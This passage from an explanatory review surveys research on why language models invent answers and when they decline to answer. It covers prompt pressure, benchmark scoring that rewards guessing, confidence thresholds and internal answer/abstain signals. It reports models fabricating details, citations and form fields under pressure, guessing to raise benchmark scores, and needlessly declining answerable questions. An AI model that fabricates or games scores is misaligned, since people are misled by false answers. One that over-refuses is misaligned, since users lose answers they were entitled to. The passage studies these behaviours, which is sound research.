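Other parts of a prompt can work against a warning. In the free-recall condition of *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, for example, the system prompt includes "Only cite papers you are confident exist" followed by "List at least 8 papers." A model that is confident of only five papers cannot follow both instructions. It may be more likely to follow the quota, because the number of papers is easy to check and confidence is not.

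Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, studied pressure of this kind with images. They generated 600 synthetic images in which the detail in question was missing or illegible, such as a clock without hands. They asked about each image in five ways:

- as a passive observation;
- as a request that allowed the model to hold back;
- as an explicit task;
- with strict rules for the format of the answer;
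- as a coercive command that forbade refusal.

Human annotators judged whether each reply invented something. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination because the image could not support one.

The rate did not rise steadily with the pressure. In an example with an illegible access card, the model honestly refused at the first level and invented answers with increasing confidence at the next two. At the fourth level, where the prompt demanded a fixed format, it produced a complete card number. It refused again at the fifth level, where the prompt used abusive language.

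Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile language triggers the refusals that developers train into models for safety, while a polite demand for a fixed format does not. If so, the drop at the highest level has little to do with honesty, and hostile prompts would not be a sensible way to get accurate answers. *Tone Matters* describes the drop as consistent in its introduction, but its abstract says that not all models sustained it under the greatest pressure. The experiment covered only three small, compressed open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it does not show how larger models respond.

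A fixed format can have a very large effect on text as well. Software often asks a model to fill in a form with named fields so that another program can read the result. *PhantomFill* (2026) examined fields for which the model had no information and found that changing the output format raised fabrication from 2% to 100%. The model invented evidence of public opinion, such as crowds, consensus or backlash. A model that handles a missing fact honestly in a paragraph may therefore invent it in a form. The obvious remedy is to allow a value such as "not stated" in the field, so that the model can abstain as it can in ordinary text when given permission.

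Asking for citations can also raise the fabrication rate, though the evidence is less clear. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compared a cue to cite with a control text of the same length. On questions with no correct citation, models fabricated in 60.75% of cases with the cue and 68.08% with the control. Something other than the request for citations must have contributed, at least in that group. The researchers draw no conclusion from the higher rate with the control.

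Asking for brevity might also add pressure, because a short answer leaves little room for a caveat. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with prime numbers supports part of this idea, since models made far more errors when they answered yes or no before working through the problem. However, the researchers did not tell the models to be brief, and a brief answer can still be "I don't know".

### Correct answers lost to needless abstention

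An instruction can reduce hallucination by making a model decline more questions, whether or not they are answerable. *Dr. No* (2026) reports this effect in models that answer questions about images. On one set of questions, a system prompt that encouraged refusal substantially raised accuracy on the unanswerable ones, but accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed. On a second set, average accuracy improved, apparently because the models became more cautious in general rather than better at choosing when to abstain.

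The researchers summarised the first result with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of two scores is low:

harmonic mean = 2ab / (a + b)

For example, a model that handles 90% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones correctly has an ordinary average of 55% but a harmonic mean of 33%. It would score 90% on a benchmark that reports only the unanswerable questions.

A prompt's wording alone can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o declined 72.2% of SimpleQA's short factual questions under a cautionary prompt, but 34.6% under a neutral prompt that still allowed abstention. In all eight comparisons, and with both prompts, models declined a larger share of the questions they would have got wrong than of those they would have got right.

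That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the extra abstentions under the cautionary prompt were well chosen. An example with assumed numbers makes the difference clear. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, of which the model would answer 400 correctly if it had to answer everything. Suppose also that, under the neutral prompt, it declines wrong answers 30 percentage points more often than right ones. If x is the share of right answers it declines, then:

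400x + 600(x + 0.30) = 346

This gives x = 16.6%, so the model declines 66 questions it would have got right and 280 it would have got wrong. The cautionary prompt raises the total to 722. The effect on correct answers depends on whether the gap between the two shares stays at 30 points or widens, for instance to 60:

| | Neutral prompt, gap of 30 points | Cautionary prompt, gap of 30 points | Cautionary prompt, gap of 60 points |
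|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, would have been right | 66 | 217 | 145 |
| Declined, would have been wrong | 280 | 505 | 577 |
| Right answers given | 334 | 183 | 255 |
| Wrong answers given | 320 | 95 | 23 |
| Right answers among those attempted | 51% | 66% | 92% |

If the gap stays at 30 points, the extra caution removes 225 wrong answers and 151 right ones. Dropping the same number of answers at random would have removed about 184 wrong and 192 right. The extra abstentions are therefore somewhat better chosen than random ones, but two in five still replace a right answer. The model looks much more reliable because a larger share of its remaining answers is correct, but it gives little more than half as many right answers as before.

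Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The prompt raises the score from 14 to 88 if each wrong answer loses a full point, but lowers it from 174 to about 136 if each loses half a point. The caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. If the gap widens to 60 points, the same prompt improves the score under both rules. Readers cannot distinguish these two cases from the hallucination rate and the abstention rate alone.

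Models also abstain often in studies that do not compare prompts. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%, which the researchers consider too many to be useful. The results do not show how many of those questions the models would have answered correctly, so some of the caution may have been justified. The benefit of declining is clearer in two smaller models on the same benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.80% of the questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, which means that Llama declined about 31% and Gemma less than 3%. Llama's caution did not leave it with fewer correct answers than Gemma, though it may have known more than it stated.

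### Permission to abstain on longer problems

Most of these experiments vary the instruction or the task difficulty, but not both. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) comes closest to varying both. The researchers added an "Unknown" option to problems with different numbers of steps, and models chose it more often on problems with more steps.

Users would want some of that increase, because longer problems offer more chances of error. But the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would solve about 86% of three-step problems and fail about 14%. If it declined 20% of them, at least 6% of the three-step problems would be ones it declined but could have solved, even if it also declined every problem it would have failed.

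Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the abstention rate by at most 7.4 points, so randomness explains little of the abstention. Training mattered more in small models, where versions trained to follow instructions were more accurate than their base models but also more likely to choose "Unknown" needlessly. The researchers think that this training mixes problems that have no answer with problems that are merely hard, so the model learns to treat them alike. In the two largest models of the family, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the instruction-trained versions were still more accurate, but the difference in abstention largely disappeared.

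## Why an instruction not to guess has limited effect

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example and gives two reasons why models guess. A model trained to imitate text will make some errors even if the text contains none, and developers then score models in a way that rewards guessing.

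In April 2026 *Nature* published *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). This is evidently the revised version of the same paper, since it has the same four authors, main theorems and survey of benchmarks. It adds an experiment with stated scoring rules and replaces the birthday question with one about what "PGGB" stands for, to which three chatbots gave three different wrong answers.

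Both arguments explain why a model guesses. The effect of an instruction not to guess also depends on how well the model can detect gaps in its knowledge, and on how it has been trained to respond to phrases like "if you know".

### Errors from error-free text

A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It would make no errors if it always wrote "I don't know", or if it only recited training text that contained no false statements. In either case, though, it would be poor at predicting new text, which is what this stage of training rewards.

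Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to judge come from the same source as the training text, and half are random errors. To use the model as a judge, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of valid statements, they prove that:

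error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures calibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to all statements above the cut-off with the share of real text those statements make up.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. It can place an error above the cut-off. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. The model can also place valid statements below the cut-off. If δ is small, it still gives about the right total probability to everything below the cut-off. The valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

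Training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training favours such adjustments.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the birthday never appears in the training text and a model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, each date gets less than 1/364, the cutoff for classifying a reply as valid. The model therefore classifies every reply as invalid and is wrong on the valid half of the test. The lower bound on its error rate is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

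The link to facts seen once comes from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a model has read many birthdays, and 20% of the statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then roughly 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday has not appeared at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. For N training examples, the full bound is:

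error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The correction for sample size is large unless N is very large. If 20% of facts are seen once and δ is zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million, but gives no guarantee for 10,000. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so in this simplified setting the share of facts seen once is a good prediction of the error rate as well as a minimum.

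Adding "I don't know" to the training text only partly reduces guessing. If birthday questions in that text are followed by a date 70% of the time and by "I don't know" the other 30%, regardless of the person, a model that imitates it will state a date about 70% of the time for people it knows nothing about.

### How far the bound reaches

The theorem covers base models, but almost everyone who writes "answer only if you know" is using a model with further training. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows such a system because its δ is large. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The bound therefore explains where the tendency to guess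 comes from, but does not limit what an instruction can achieve after further training.

*Innovation* (2026) also criticizes the definition of a fact in the 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which the bound extends. That framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The framework also left out prompts. The 2025 paper adds them and allows errors to be defined as plausible falsehoods. These changes answer most of the criticism, but the paper still assumes that the training data contain no errors.

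Invented references fit the theory less well. Researchers list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so relatively few published works should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Invented references do not contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but the share of facts seen once does not explain them.

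### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train models further partly to remove such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that many remain because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even that guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to replies that do not help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score below an invented answer.

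Kalai and colleagues showed the effect in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions with no scoring rule, then with a rule that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should make its best guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
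| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the rule was stated, GPT-5-mini did better.

When a benchmark counts only correct answers, a guess can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. The claim that this grading causes models to guess is still an inference, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different grading. Training experiments by Song and colleagues give the claim some support, since rewarding only correct answers made models abstain less. But developers have produced models that seldom guess, such as Gemini 4 Argon, while most well-known benchmarks still counted only correct answers. Benchmark grading is therefore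 probably one of several reasons models guess.

### Stating how sure is sure enough

Like the AA-Omniscience prompt, "if you know" doesn't specify how sure the model has to be. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, along with a scoring rule under which answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being correct exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

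If the model has a probability q of being right, its average score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The model gains on average by answering exactly when its confidence, q, is greater than the threshold, t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average if it answered. With no penalty, the same guess would score +0.6 on average.

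| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

Benchmarks have penalised errors before, but usually without telling the model. A hidden penalty favours models whose usual level of caution happens to suit it. If the penalty is stated, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors would do more harm. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people rarely include a confidence threshold in real requests.

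### Whether models obey a stated threshold

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a scoring rule to each question that gave partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. Raising the threshold made all four models abstain more.

The rule did not affect the models enough. At the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means the share of correct answers among those attempted was below the threshold. So when the rule made it worth answering only above 90% confidence, fewer than 90% of the answers were right.

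Kalai and colleagues also tried a check that does not depend on the model following a threshold. The model answers the question twice in separate runs, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores when a wrong answer costs one point:

| Model | Plain question | 50% threshold stated | Two-answer check | Both |
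|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the threshold helped every model, but comparing answers from two runs helped Gemini and GPT-5 much more. Based on the published scores, this check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Disagreement between runs provided useful information that GPT-5 did not use, or did not fully use, when given the scoring rule. The same check would have detected that DeepSeek gave three different birthdays.

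The experiment doesn't show why the models fell short of the higher thresholds. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or estimated them well and then answered anyway. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* suggests that models do answer despite low confidence too, since telling them to base the decision on their stated confidence changed almost nothing. The *Nature* test also covers only short factual questions, with every model at its default settings.

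The instruction "answer only if you know" works reliably only under three conditions. The model's internal state must differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Training must have taught the model to use that difference to decide when to abstain in response to the instruction. The resulting tendency to abstain must also be stronger than the tendency to answer.

### A signal that support is missing

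There is good evidence for such a signal on unanswerable questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three kinds of unanswerable questions: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which was missing. The set for each kind also included answerable questions.

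Before a model writes anything, it scores every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". If this difference, or margin, is positive, the model is more likely to answer than abstain. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

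When an answerable question was paired at random with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. The models therefore contained some information about which questions they could answer. But the margin was also positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model.

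The models were also inclined to abstain on 32% of the questions that did have an answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the internal activity behind the margin, which reduced this figure to 12.7% and raised the overall share of right decisions from about 69% to 81%. A similar network that read randomly chosen parts of the model left that share at about 69%. The models contained better information about whether a question had an answer than their behaviour showed, although a network trained on labelled examples may be able to use information that the model itself cannot.

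This experiment doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that do have answers, such as Kalai's birthday, but the SimpleQA results do. By default, GPT-5-mini attempted 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. Telling it to guess made it answer another 61.7% of the questions, but raised the share of all questions it got right by only 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the added answers were right. By default, then, GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which it could not have done without some usable signal of which questions those were.

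Training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Known facts that lose to a familiar association

A model may also have the relevant fact and still give the wrong answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a model is asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The model may pick Einstein because so much of its training text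 connects him with relativity.

Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when Hu and colleagues asked about the relevant facts separately.

A second set of 500 questions concerns everyday decisions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. DeepSeek's model got 36.4% of the questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. Most of these mistakes are better described as faulty reasoning than fabrication.

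An instruction to answer only if sure has little effect in these cases, probably because the familiar association makes the wrong answer seem certain even though the model has the facts. Simhi and colleagues' results with truthfulness prompts fit this account. An instruction to check every condition in the question might help more, but Hu and colleagues' main comparison does not test this.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. Under their assumptions, the odds of the shortcut answer over the right one are at least roughly:

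frequency of the shortcut association in training ÷ frequency of the right one

If the shortcut is ten times as common as the correct association, the model would choose it about ten times out of eleven. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change which of the two associations seems more plausible. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because no wording could help if it were true. Hu and colleagues present it as a simplified case, suited to associations that rarely occur together in training. Gemini's 3.6% error rate shows that a model can usually take account of the decisive detail, even in questions written to mislead it.

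### Training that connects the words to the signal

A model with a good internal signal of whether it knows an answer still has to learn that "if you know" refers to that signal. Ordinary text does little to teach this. People often write "if you know" as a courtesy, and those who don't know tend not to reply, so most replies in the training data probably contain an answer.

Further training can teach a model to act on permission to abstain. In Song and colleagues' experiment, three of the four small models had mostly ignored that permission, but began to use it after training that rewarded them for abstaining on unanswerable problems.

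A recent commercial model can respond strongly to a sentence about guessing. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%. But an instruction to guess is easier to follow than an instruction not to, because a model can obey it by answering everything, without judging what it knows. To obey "answer only above 90% confidence", a model has to sort its possible answers by how likely they are to be right, and the four models in the *Nature* experiment did this only partly.

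This makes it hard to predict how well a given warning will work with a given model. Developers rarely publish which instructions they used in training, so a user cannot tell whether "do not make anything up" resembles one they rewarded the model for following. Differences in these training instructions may explain part of the spread of guess rates on AA-Omniscience.

### The push to answer

Even with a signal and suitable training, the tendency to answer may be stronger. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that push towards answering or abstaining. A model consists of many components in successive layers, and each adds its own contribution to the margin. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component, which could let its output through or block it, and proceeded in three steps:

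- They set the gates so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones.
- They then applied pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed shut were classed as promoting abstention.
- Starting again from the first setting, they applied pressure to shut every gate. Components whose gates stayed open were classed as promoting an answer.

Between 2% and 12% of a model's components promoted either an answer or abstention. Those that promote an answer tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tendency to answer builds up first, and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

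They tested this by amplifying each group. Making the answer-promoting components ten times as strong almost eliminated needless abstention, but making the abstention-promoting components even a thousand times as strong did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

Moderately amplifying the abstention group of components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Cautionary prompts often produce the same kind of trade-off. An instruction not to guess may work similarly, by making the model more likely to abstain in general without making it better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This is an inference from direct evidence about the components, because Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments vary the questions and the components, not a warning against guessing.

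Removing the components that supposedly promote an answer made the models answer more often, which does not fit the simple picture of two opposing forces. 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. If so, simply weakening them would not make a model more honest.

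Other instructions in the same prompt may further weaken an instruction not to guess. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve requirements for a short text, such as avoiding a letter, including certain words or writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked every requirement. When given one requirement, the models met it about 71% of the time. When given eight, they met each one about 41% of the time on average, and all eight only 5.7% of the time. Even GPT-5.5, the best model, met all its requirements less than half the time when given seven or more. Planning before writing made no difference, and self-correction or up to five attempts let the models handle only one or two more requirements.

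This is indirect evidence about fabrication, since a program that checks letters and paragraphs cannot detect invented statements. Vasileva also found that as more requirements were added, compliance fell most for those a model has to track throughout the text and hardly changed for simple yes-or-no decisions. "Say you don't know if you don't know" is close to a single decision when the question has a one-line answer. In a long report, the model has to apply it to every claim, so a warning at the top of a crowded system prompt may have much less effect there, though no experiment described here tests that directly.

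### Why long calculations are a harder case

The theory about facts seen once does little to explain errors in arithmetic. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model cannot work out one person's from another's, but sums follow rules that a model can learn from other sums. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to a model poorly suited to the task. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", again with the condition "If you know". Despite the condition, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. One difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, correctly counted one D by spelling the word out letter by letter.

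The evidence for an internal signal is much weaker for a slip in the middle of a calculation than for an unanswerable question. Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin before the first token, when a model about to carry out 40 steps has not yet made a mistake and the question looks answerable, as it is. A later slip may leave no sign that support is lacking, because the next step uses a wrong product like any other number. GPT-4 rejected many of its own false factorisations in a new session, which suggests that models can sometimes detect such errors when asked. It does not show that they detect them while calculating, or that an instruction would make them check.

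A missing input, such as a tax rate, should be easier for the model to detect, because the situation resembles the questions with a missing document. An instruction to report missing figures therefore has a better chance of working. But the gap may become apparent only at step 30, after the model has written a page of working towards a final figure. It is not known whether the signal is still strong enough by then, because Nguyen and colleagues have only partly examined what happens once a model has started writing.

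Running the calculation twice and comparing the answers could provide the missing signal of an error, because two separate runs are unlikely to make the same random slip. At 99% accuracy per step, a hundred-step calculation succeeds 37% of the time, and two independent runs both succeed about 13% of the time. Nearly every answer the runs agreed on would be right, but the system would decline about 87% of the problems. At 99.9% per step, it would decline only about 18%. The check would not catch an error that both runs share, such as using the wrong formula, being misled by a detail in the prompt, or filling in a missing value with a familiar one from a textbook.
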